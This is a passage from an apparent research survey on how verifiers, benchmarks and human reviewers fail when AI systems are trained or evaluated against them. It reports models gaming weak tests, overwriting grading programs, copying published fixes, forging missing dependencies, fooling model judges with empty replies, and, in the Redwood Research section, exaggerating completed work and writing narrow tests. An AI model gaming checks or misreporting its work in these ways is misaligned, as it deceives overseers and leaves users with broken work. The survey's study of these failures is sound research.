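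OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The auditors chose tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500, and the auditors didn't review the other 362, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark, though it is sometimes taken as that.

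Nearly all the flaws in this audit were wrong rejections, as we would expect, because the auditors sampled tasks that models had failed. If a task's tests accept bad patches, models will seem to solve it, so it won't appear in such a sample.

Tests that reject correct answers can also distort scores. OpenAI found evidence that models whose training data included the tasks were more likely to pass, because that data gave them details that the tests required but the task descriptions left out. Such tests can therefore favour a model that reproduces the original fix from its training data over one that produces a good fix of its own.

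OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but five months later OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. After AI agents investigated them, a researcher judged 200 to be broken, while a separate team of engineers counted 249. Most of these again had overly strict tests or unclear instructions. The first review found that 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had, as their main fault, tests that would let an incomplete fix pass, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

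Finding more wrong acceptances requires submitting wrong patches. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model try to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then compared each passing patch's behavior with that of the human fix. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, the tests for 22.4% of the tasks accepted one that behaved differently from the human fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

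Gupta and Joshi's survey gives 28.5% for this experiment, based on an earlier version of the paper. Rajan has since lowered the figure, because on three of the 14 tasks first counted as exploitable, the supposedly wrong patches were the correct fix. The lower figure may still be too high, since a patch can differ from the human fix without being wrong. If only differences on cases described in the problem report are counted, the rates are 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one. The attackers had also seen part of the human fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, the stronger attacker's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these numbers is precise. But changing only the attacker more than doubled the rate, so the number of wrong patches that pass depends on the generator as well as the tests.

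Even if a task accepts a wrong patch in a deliberate attack, it might never receive one in practice, so Rajan also examined patches that had already passed. Some came from model training data and others from public leaderboards.

| Source of the passing patches | Patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, training data | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym, training data | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
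| Open-SWE-Traces, training data | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2, leaderboard | 142 | 4 (2.8%) |
| DeepSWE, leaderboard | 1,344 | 12 (0.9%) |

Some of the wrong patches handled only the cases in the tests, and others fixed only part of the problem. Language models made all these judgements, and no person reviewed them. For SWE-smith, the rate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on which model reviews had to agree.

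Rajan regards the leaderboard counts as lower bounds and describes another audit, TestJack, that gives far higher figures. TestJack writes new tests for each passing patch and keeps those that the reference solution passes. It refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, and 43.5% of those on DeepSWE, where Rajan found 0.9% to be wrong. The two audits examined different models and attempts, and Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it broke a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. These differences may explain part of the gap, but nobody yet has a dependable estimate of how many passing patches are wrong.

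### Model judges

A model judge is a language model used to check whether a response is good enough. Its verdict depends on how the response reads, which a generator can change without improving the work.

Judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. But some judges are strict. In another experiment, a learned reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

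Some judges can be made to approve a response that contains no answer. When researchers tried several such responses, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. These are older models, but larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Judges also make many of the same mistakes, so in one study nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones would.

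Giving a model judge less to decide can make checking much more accurate. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on chores in a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or booking a cab. People labelled 450 runs as successes or failures. A model judge alone accepted 83% of the successful runs, but only 53% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. The paper's own verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of the actions the task requires. It matches identifiers exactly, checks the order and timing, and uses a language model only for free text. It accepted 95% of the successful runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. People had to write the list of required actions for each task, so the method works only where somebody can specify success in that much detail.

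An accurate judge doesn't help if its instructions are poor. When developers train models on open-ended tasks, the judge often marks each response against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained models against medical rubrics. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited rubric items that the responses didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But better marking didn't make up for what the rubric left out. When other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts.

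The pattern also appears in robotics. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and finds that a high score is weaker evidence about the task when the verdict is easier to obtain, comes earlier or is given more often. Human judgement is closest to what people want from the robot, but it is slow to obtain. A robot model's own confidence takes almost no effort to read, but it is only an indirect guide to whether the task succeeded.

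### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

Proof checkers come closest to a verifier that never accepts an error. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. A person, or increasingly a language model, must first translate the intended problem into that statement, and the kernel doesn't check the translation.

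Subtraction is an easy example. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. Suppose a translator uses natural numbers for a problem about all whole numbers, including negative ones. The false claim "a − b is never negative" becomes true, and the kernel correctly accepts a one-line proof of it. The true claim "(a − b) + b = a" becomes false, because (2 − 3) + 3 now equals 3, and the kernel correctly rejects any attempted proof.

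Translators also leave out parts of problems. One problem required proving an inequality and finding the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its formal version required only the inequality. In another benchmark, an earlier translation contained contradictory assumptions, which made the theorem trivial to prove because anything follows from a contradiction.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on five widely used benchmarks in 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a machine could confirm the defect in 398 cases. These totals are not an error rate, because many of the versions contain copies of the same problems, some warnings are false alarms, and half the confirmed defects came from one benchmark that had Lean accept certain statements without proof. Automated checks of this kind can't find a missing assumption, because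 that requires comparing the statement with what its author meant. The researchers asked language models to make this comparison on 92 problems selected for known errors. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so an expert would still have to read every flagged statement.

The defects can raise or lower scores. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems with confirmed defects. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, some statements were weaker than intended, and strengthening them lowered the provers' scores. If a benchmark contains both kinds of defect, their effects can partly cancel, so its overall score may look reasonable while many individual results are wrong.

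Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124, an open problem from a collection posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. This kind of failure can happen even when the system isn't looking for loopholes. A prover that searches for any valid proof will tend to find the easiest one, and a mistake in the statement may make a very easy proof possible.

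The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let some incomplete proofs appear finished. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 involved this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. In a later test, Rajan found a benchmark task that accepted a proof that had bypassed the kernel's check, so the kernel's guarantee did not apply to it.

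Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, most benchmark problems have no accepted formal statement to compare a translation with, and neither does most new research.

### Reward hacking without planted faults

Many experiments on reward hacking use a flaw that the researchers planted, but others have found reward hacking where the flaws arose from ordinary design decisions.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Helff and colleagues, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), in which the task was to infer a rule from examples. Suppose a list of animals marks the robin and the duck "yes" and the cat "no". A good answer would be "it has feathers". The checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label, so a model could pass by listing the robin and the duck. Models trained with verifiable rewards did the equivalent, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In training, the checker's reward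 and the true reward began to diverge after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10, whereas a stricter checker kept it near zero. The original checker was an ordinary program that never made a mistake about the labels, but correct labels were a poor proxy for having found the rule.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues studied models that could overwrite the program that tested their work. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance stopped improving. Another six models were first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of those six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two in six is close to two in eight, so this is weak evidence that bad examples make cheating more common, though performance suffered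 more in the models that cheated after training on them. Both models whose performance collapsed belonged to the Qwen family, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

Real faults in tests don't always lead to hacking. Gupta and Joshi also report training a model on short programming exercises with incomplete tests. The exercises' original tests had accepted 15.3% of an untrained model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new exercises was almost the same as with better tests. The number of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. The gaps in these tests were probably scattered, so the model had no single trick to learn.

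The training evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and none examined agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Evidence about such agents comes from testing finished systems.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revises the benchmark that OpenAI had criticised. During the revision, a leading model copied the published solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. In a later test with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Looking up an existing fix is good practice in ordinary programming, but this test is meant to measure whether the agent can write one.

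Agents sometimes couldn't download a software component they needed because the network was closed, and a few built a fake one. A Gemini model did this on three tasks, and Opus 5 and a model called Inkling did it too. The fakes passed the tests in the agent's workspace but failed when Dan and colleagues applied only the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and reran the tests.

Such behaviour is much more common in some models than in others. Gupta and Joshi tested 13 leading models on a different benchmark for agents that use tools, and report that the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

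### Whether repairs hold

People find and fix these faults, but some remain even after repeated repairs. The longest test of this so far is SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it abandoned that set and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, and in July it withdrew the recommendation. Dan and colleagues then had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on SWE-Bench Pro, repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. In November, Rajan attacked a sample of 100 of the revised version's 642 tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch. On another 35, a patch passed but Rajan couldn't determine whether it was correct.

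The revision worked well against wrong rejections. The categories that Dan and colleagues report add up to 403 tasks, out of 480, with faults that could make a correct solution fail. Earlier systems had all failed 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions the engineers corrected, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the revised benchmark, and other leading systems solve the four tasks it fails.

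The engineers gave wrong acceptances much less attention. Only 34 of the 480 tasks were on the list because their tests were inadequate. The engineers removed 33 of them and strengthened the tests for one, since their policy was not to write new tests. Rajan's result therefore mostly reflects a repair effort aimed at wrong rejections, and it doesn't show that careful repairs fail.

That imbalance arises because people investigate when a test rejects good work, but when it accepts bad work, the result looks like a success and nobody has reason to check. Ordinary use is therefore least likely to reveal the errors that reward hacking depends on.

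Some repairs do reduce wrong acceptances. Grading in a clean copy of the project stops every forgery that depends on changes outside the patch, including ones nobody has tried yet, although Dan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop forgeries inside the patch. Gupta and Joshi report that tightening the grading of tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing how many tasks the agents completed. Rajan describes a project that repeatedly attacked and repaired the graders of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. This lowered Opus 5's success rate at attacking them from 69.9% to 12.1%.

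Graders of scientific results also did well against an AI agent instructed to fool them, which failed on all 61 tasks it finished. But a verifier can withstand a determined attack and still have gaps. When Rajan then altered correct results in obvious ways and submitted them, five of 40 graders accepted something clearly wrong. One of the five checked only the number of rows in a table and its lowest value.

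Writing better tests is hard. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the correct fix. A model judge then rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was. Keeping only tests that the correct fix passed and the wrong patch failed produced a working test for each of the 23 exploitable tasks in the revised SWE-Bench Pro. Each new test blocks the wrong patches it was written for, but other wrong patches may still pass.

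Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who retrained learned judges on the replies with no content that had fooled them. When a model was later trained against the retrained judges, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. A fresh search then found new replies that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

People can correct a benchmark's past scores by running the same patches through better tests, but training is harder to undo. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes among the 5,016 worked examples in SWE-smith's data and wrote tests that catch 290 of them. By then, the developers had already trained a model on the worked examples.

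## Verification that is slow, expensive or partial

Better tests can remove many of the errors found in SWE-bench, but only where somebody can write the tests and run them in time. Some results take years to confirm or cost more to check than to produce. Others have important qualities that no available check covers. In all these cases, a proxy can diverge from its goal even if everyone is honest and nobody looks for loopholes.

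### Outcomes that take years

To test a new diet like the one in Wei's example, researchers would have to persuade thousands of volunteers to follow it, then wait to see whether they lived longer than thousands who didn't. More money would pay for more volunteers and a more precise result, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked. The results of a well-run diet trial may closely track how good the diet is, but the trial is far too slow.

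Slow verification delays improvement because each round has to wait for the results of the last one. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, and if every step had needed a five-year trial, it would have lasted 52,000 years. Testing a thousand diets side by side would produce a thousand results after five years, but only one round of learning.

In practice, researchers would look for an early sign of success, such as weight lost after three months. This is again a proxy, which outcome checking was meant to replace. A diet very low in carbohydrate makes people lose water in the first few weeks, and this counts as weight loss. If the researchers try hundreds of diets and keep those with the best three-month results, they will tend to select diets that cause such quick losses, whether or not anybody lives longer.

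### One failed launch and 100 contributors

Even a final, accurate outcome may reveal little about any one person's work. Suppose 100 people each build one part of a satellite, and the satellite works only if every part does. Each person makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all the parts work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The satellite fails. The probability that the woman who built the backup connector made a mistake is now

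0.01 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 1.6%.

Before the launch it was 1%, so her manager has learned almost nothing about her from the failure. Engineers could investigate which part caused it, but that might be a large and expensive project, and the satellite may have burned up.

Repeating the project would help, but very slowly. If she made mistakes 10% of the time instead of 1%, the success rate would fall from 36.6% to 33.3%, and her manager would need about 800 launches to distinguish that from bad luck. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with the separate steps of an answer, but it can average over a great many answers, which isn't possible with a project that happens once.

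The usual solution is to inspect each part before the launch. Inspection is a quick way to judge one person's work, but it is another proxy, because two parts can each pass and still not fit together, for example if one team worked in inches and the other in centimetres.

### When an answer key pays for itself

Some checks take a lot of work to prepare and hardly any to use. Let F be the fixed cost of building the check, c the cost of each use, and p the cost of producing one piece of work. For n pieces of work, checking costs F + nc in total and producing costs np. If c is less than p, checking is cheaper overall once

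n > F / (p − c).

If c is equal to p or greater, checking never becomes cheaper, however large n is. Here are three cases with invented but plausible figures:

| Work to be checked | Preparing the check (F) | Each check (c) | Producing one (p) | Checking is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to one maths problem, with a key | 1 hour | 6 seconds | 20 minutes | 4 answers |
| Attempts at one program, with a test suite | 40 hours | 1 minute | 8 hours | 6 attempts |
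| Essays full of factual claims | none | 16 hours | 3 hours | never |

Wei calls the preparation "front-loading", and by the formula it saves time only if it is spread over many attempts at the same task. For 5,000 attempts at one program, building and running the tests takes about 123 hours, while writing that many programs by hand would take 40,000 hours. The method therefore suits reinforcement learning, where a model attempts the same question many times. But a company that needs 5,000 different programs would have to write 5,000 test suites, spending 40 hours on each to check 8 hours of work.

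Preparation can also make checking easier without making it trivial. Wei gives the example of asking someone to name a Dutch footballer. With a list of famous players, a checker can verify most answers immediately, but will still have to look up obscure players. Preparation hardly helps with essays, since each one makes different claims.

The formula leaves out the work that mistakes cause. Suppose the test suite passes 1,000 programs, 2% of them are wrong, and each wrong one later takes 100 hours to fix. Fixing those 20 programs takes 2,000 hours, while building the suite and running it on all 1,000 took less than 60. A check can therefore look efficient because someone else has to fix the errors it misses.

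The formula also treats p as fixed, but AI is lowering it. If a programmer takes eight hours to write a change and a colleague takes half an hour to review it, checking takes a sixteenth as long as producing. If a model writes the change in ten minutes, the same half-hour review takes three times as long as the writing.

### Code review when code is cheap

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

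The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of company-wide changes that applied whether or not people used AI. When the researchers compared each developer with their own past output and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was 1.46 times as many.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were later about 310, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

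The engineers don't seem to have inflated their pull request counts by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Human checking became thinner because there was more to check.

It is less clear whether the software suffered. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, so the results can't rule out a decline in quality. They also call their estimates an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere, because the company had many new projects and didn't limit AI spending.

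A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed code further, through to its release. It compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by up to 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions made available to users) rose by 30%.

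The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair, because the commit figure includes autonomous agents, which can't publish releases and so aren't in the release figure. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. The gap is still wide, and Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human work later in the process that AI hasn't sped up as much. In their simplified model of production, people and AI are strong complements, so extra code is worth little without extra human effort.

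That human effort includes more than reviewing. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, quotes the researchers as saying that developers must still "test, polish, and iterate toward market fit". The study can't separate the time spent checking a program from the time spent deciding what it should do, but it shows that the amount of code can rise greatly without a similar rise in finished software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but their total use in the first three months did not. The new apps may be worse, or people may be slow to find them.

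Figures from Faros AI, a software analytics company, support the same conclusion as the company study. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that, in teams with high AI adoption, merged pull requests rose by 98%, review time by 91% and bugs by 9%. The small rise in bugs is reassuring only if people still find the same share of them, and hurried reviewers may miss more.

Companies disagree about whether humans should review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that wants humans involved at every step and another that sees human review as the obstacle. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A company that does this saves reviewers' time but depends on its automatic checks to cover everything it cares about.

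### Rewarding only what can be measured

Automatic checks usually cover some qualities and leave out others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks and an employer who can measure the results of some tasks better than others. If time spent on one task makes the others more burdensome, rewarding the tasks that are easier to measure draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples is that teachers paid by test scores may neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking.

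Suppose a programmer spends a hours a day on features, which tests can check, and b hours on security and tidy code, which they can't. She gets 6 units of satisfaction from an hour of either. Her employer adds a bonus of w for each hour's worth of tested features. Long days tire her, and an hour on one kind of work makes the other kind more tiring too. She chooses a and b to make this as large as possible:

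(6 + w)a + 6b − ½(a² + ab + b²).

The solution is a = 4 + 4w/3 and b = 4 − 2w/3, for bonuses up to 6. Suppose also that the product is worth a × b to the employer, because features are useless in a program that anyone can break into, and a secure program with no features is useless as well. Ignoring the cost of the bonus, we get:

| Bonus (w) | Hours on features (a) | Hours on security and upkeep (b) | Value of the product (a × b) |
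|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The tests are accurate in every row, and the programmer never cheats. A small bonus helps because she works longer and spends only slightly less time on security. With the largest bonus, she produces three times as many features as with no bonus, but the product is worthless. An employer who looked only at the test results would think the largest bonus had worked best.

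Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should sometimes reward the measured task weakly, or pay a fixed salary, even if the measurement is good. They also suggest dividing the work so that one person could do the easily measured tasks for a bonus while another does the rest for a salary.

It's easy to write code that passes its tests but is bad in ways they don't cover. A login page might insert whatever the user types straight into a database command. The tests use the names of ordinary users and pass, but an attacker can type part of a command instead of a name and read the whole database. Or a program might repeat the same tax calculation in 12 places. It gives the right totals until the tax rate changes and somebody updates only 11 of them.

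A language model doesn't get tired, so the model of effort doesn't apply exactly. But training on tests has a similar effect if the neglected quality makes passing harder. Code that rejects suspicious input is longer and may reject input that a test requires it to accept. If security doesn't lower test scores, training on the tests gives no particular reason for security to get worse.

The evidence on whether AI makes code harder to maintain is mixed. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor sped up for a while but became more complex in the long term. In a controlled experiment they also cite, developers who later extended code written with AI help had no more trouble with it than with other code. Neither result isolates the effect of training a model on tests.

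### Three minutes to judge an answer

People can notice qualities that tests leave out, so human judgement is the obvious supplement, but human judges have limited time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how well people check a model's work before and after the model is trained for human approval.

In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide which answer was right, and paid them more for correct decisions. They had three minutes per decision, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could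 run it on their own tests.

The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or an imitation of it. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests. After training, evaluators approved the models' work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. They accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers from the question-answering model trained on general chatbot preferences, up from 46.7%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

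Later work has cast serious doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but question whether the original study shows this happening under standard training. In a discussion of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a commenter reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic, but the commenter finds this defence unconvincing.

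So the study is weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. The dispute has less effect on the figures from before the training, which already show poor checking. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, evaluators accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers even before the training. Those questions were probably harder than average, and evaluators were bound to miss things with three minutes for a quarter-hour's reading. But short reviews like this are common wherever people have a lot of output to check.

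Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes a researcher's experience using Anthropic's models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The researcher reports that the models often exaggerated what they had done and left out problems, mostly on tasks that a program can't easily check. The work would seem to be going well, but later turn out to have achieved much less.

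In one example, a researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model also tended to write narrow tests that were likely to pass and to avoid running the whole program. When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

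Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but the first AI's write-ups sometimes convinced it that unfinished work was complete. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. The researcher estimates that measures designed for the specific problems solved one of them by about 80% and another by about 50%.

These are one researcher's impressions. The researcher says that the projects were unusually hard and that the models have limits which can look like dishonesty. Newer models have since replaced the two in question. The researcher thought the behaviour was about 70% likely to diminish greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but expected something similar to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. Those tasks would include much research, where even a finished result can be hard to judge.

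### When a partial check is better than none

An incomplete check is better than no check if people use it once, on finished work, and change nothing else. Running a few tests on a program can't make the program worse, and may catch a mistake.

It can stop being true when a generator responds to the check. In the programmer's example, each extra unit of bonus adds 4/3 of an hour to features and takes 2/3 of an hour from security. Raising the bonus therefore helps only while an hour of features is worth more than half as much as an hour of security. With the values in the table, raising the bonus helps until it reaches 1.5, and further increases reduce the product's value. If an hour of security were always worth three times as much as an hour of features, so that the product's value was a + 3b, even the smallest bonus would reduce that value.

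Often the unmeasured qualities improve along with the measured ones, or at least don't compete with them. A partial check can then work quite well, as the incomplete programming tests did in Gupta and Joshi's experiment.

A partial check can also do harm by replacing a better one. Suppose 10 programs in every 100 have a serious flaw. Careful human review catches 80% of the flaws, so 2 get through. Automatic tests catch 60%, so 4 get through. If the two methods miss flaws independently, using both lets only 0.8 through on average. A company that uses the tests to replace its review, rather than add to it, therefore ships twice as many flaws as before. It may well feel safer anyway, because every program now comes with a list of passed tests.

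The usefulness of a partial check also depends on whether anyone optimises against it. Redwood Research reports that AI reviewers seemed to judge projects less well when the agents doing the work had been using similar reviews to decide what to do next. This observation was informal, but it suggests keeping some checks out of the process that produces the work. For instance, a company could reward its model for passing tests during training, and have security specialists attack a random sample of the finished programs without using their findings as reward.

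## Systems that improve by checking their own output

When a company keeps its security specialists' findings out of training, the verifier stays separate from the generator. Many self-improving systems instead learn from their own evaluations of their work. Developers have a practical reason to try this, since answer keys and test suites take people a long time to write, and nobody knows the answers to the hardest problems. If checking is easier than producing, a model should be able to improve by training on its own evaluations.

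The loop has the same steps as RLVR. The model writes several answers to each question, a verifier checks them, training reinforces the ones that pass, and the updated model starts again. R1-Zero's verifier was an answer key and test cases, so every round brought in outside information. A model that is its own verifier gets no outside information, so it isn't obvious how it could learn anything.

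A system can improve by checking its own output only if the verifier's verdicts contain information about correctness that the generator's answers don't yet reflect. For example, a pupil who has never learned to factorise can still solve x² − 15x + 56 = 0 by guessing and substituting each guess into the equation. Trying 7 gives 49 − 105 + 56 = 0, so 7 is right, and 8 works too. If she does this for many equations like this one and studies the guesses that passed, she may notice that the two solutions always add up to the middle number and multiply to the last one. She could already recognise a solution, but she had not been using that ability to find one. If she had approved her guesses by tossing a coin, the approved ones would have been no more likely to be right than the rest.

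### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap measures that information. It is the accuracy of the answers a model selects minus the accuracy of a single answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f after selection by g) − J(f),

where J is the average score of the answers. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

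For a verifier that passes or fails each answer, the gap follows from the acceptance formula. Let p be the generator's success rate, a and b the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, and s = pa + (1 − p)b the share of answers that pass. Selection raises accuracy from p to pa/s, so

gap = pa/s − p = p(1 − p)(a − b)/s.

Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers and 2% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 20% to 92%, a gap of 72 percentage points. The gap is zero if the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong answers more often. It is also zero if the generator is always right or always wrong, because selecting among its answers then can't change the accuracy.

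A model that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one point, however well it checks. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the room left for improvement. If the gap is 72 points and there are 80 points of room, the relative gap is 90%. They also show that one round of training raises accuracy by at least the gap, minus whatever the model loses in learning to imitate the selected answers.

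A model can select an answer by sampling many and taking the most common one, without judging them individually. Suppose it answers each of four problems correctly 40% of the time. On three of them, no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. On the fourth, it makes the same mistake half the time. With enough samples, the most common answer is correct on the first three problems and wrong on the fourth. Voting therefore scores 75%, compared with 40% for single answers, a gap of 35 points.

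Suppose that training rewards the model for agreeing with the vote until it always does. Its accuracy on a single answer rises to 75%, but all its samples now agree, so the gap is zero and further voting cannot improve it. Before training, five attempts at the trap would have included the correct answer about 92% of the time, but now they never do.

### Where models have a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in two sets of mathematics problems and then judged its own answers. With nearly every method of judging, the smallest models had no positive gap, although they got some questions right. When models reasoned step by step before scoring an answer, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in their initial training, but the absolute gap did not.

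Song and colleagues also had models check one another's work. A stronger verifier widened the gap, and a stronger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect. A fixed verifier therefore becomes less useful as the generator improves, so a self-improving system has to get better at checking as well as answering.

On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% with a single answer and about 26% after selecting among its own answers. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, even with explicit instructions for checking a grid. A short program could have checked every grid perfectly, which these models could not do. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but a model can use that difference only if it has learned how to check it. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked sudoku.

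On trivia questions, models of every size showed hardly any gap. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and selection changed this by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model that has never learned a fact has little to check its answer against.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a temporary gap between checking facts and producing them. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and tested the models throughout. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could produce it, but the gap usually closed with enough exposure to the fact. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the old answers much faster than the ability to recognise them.

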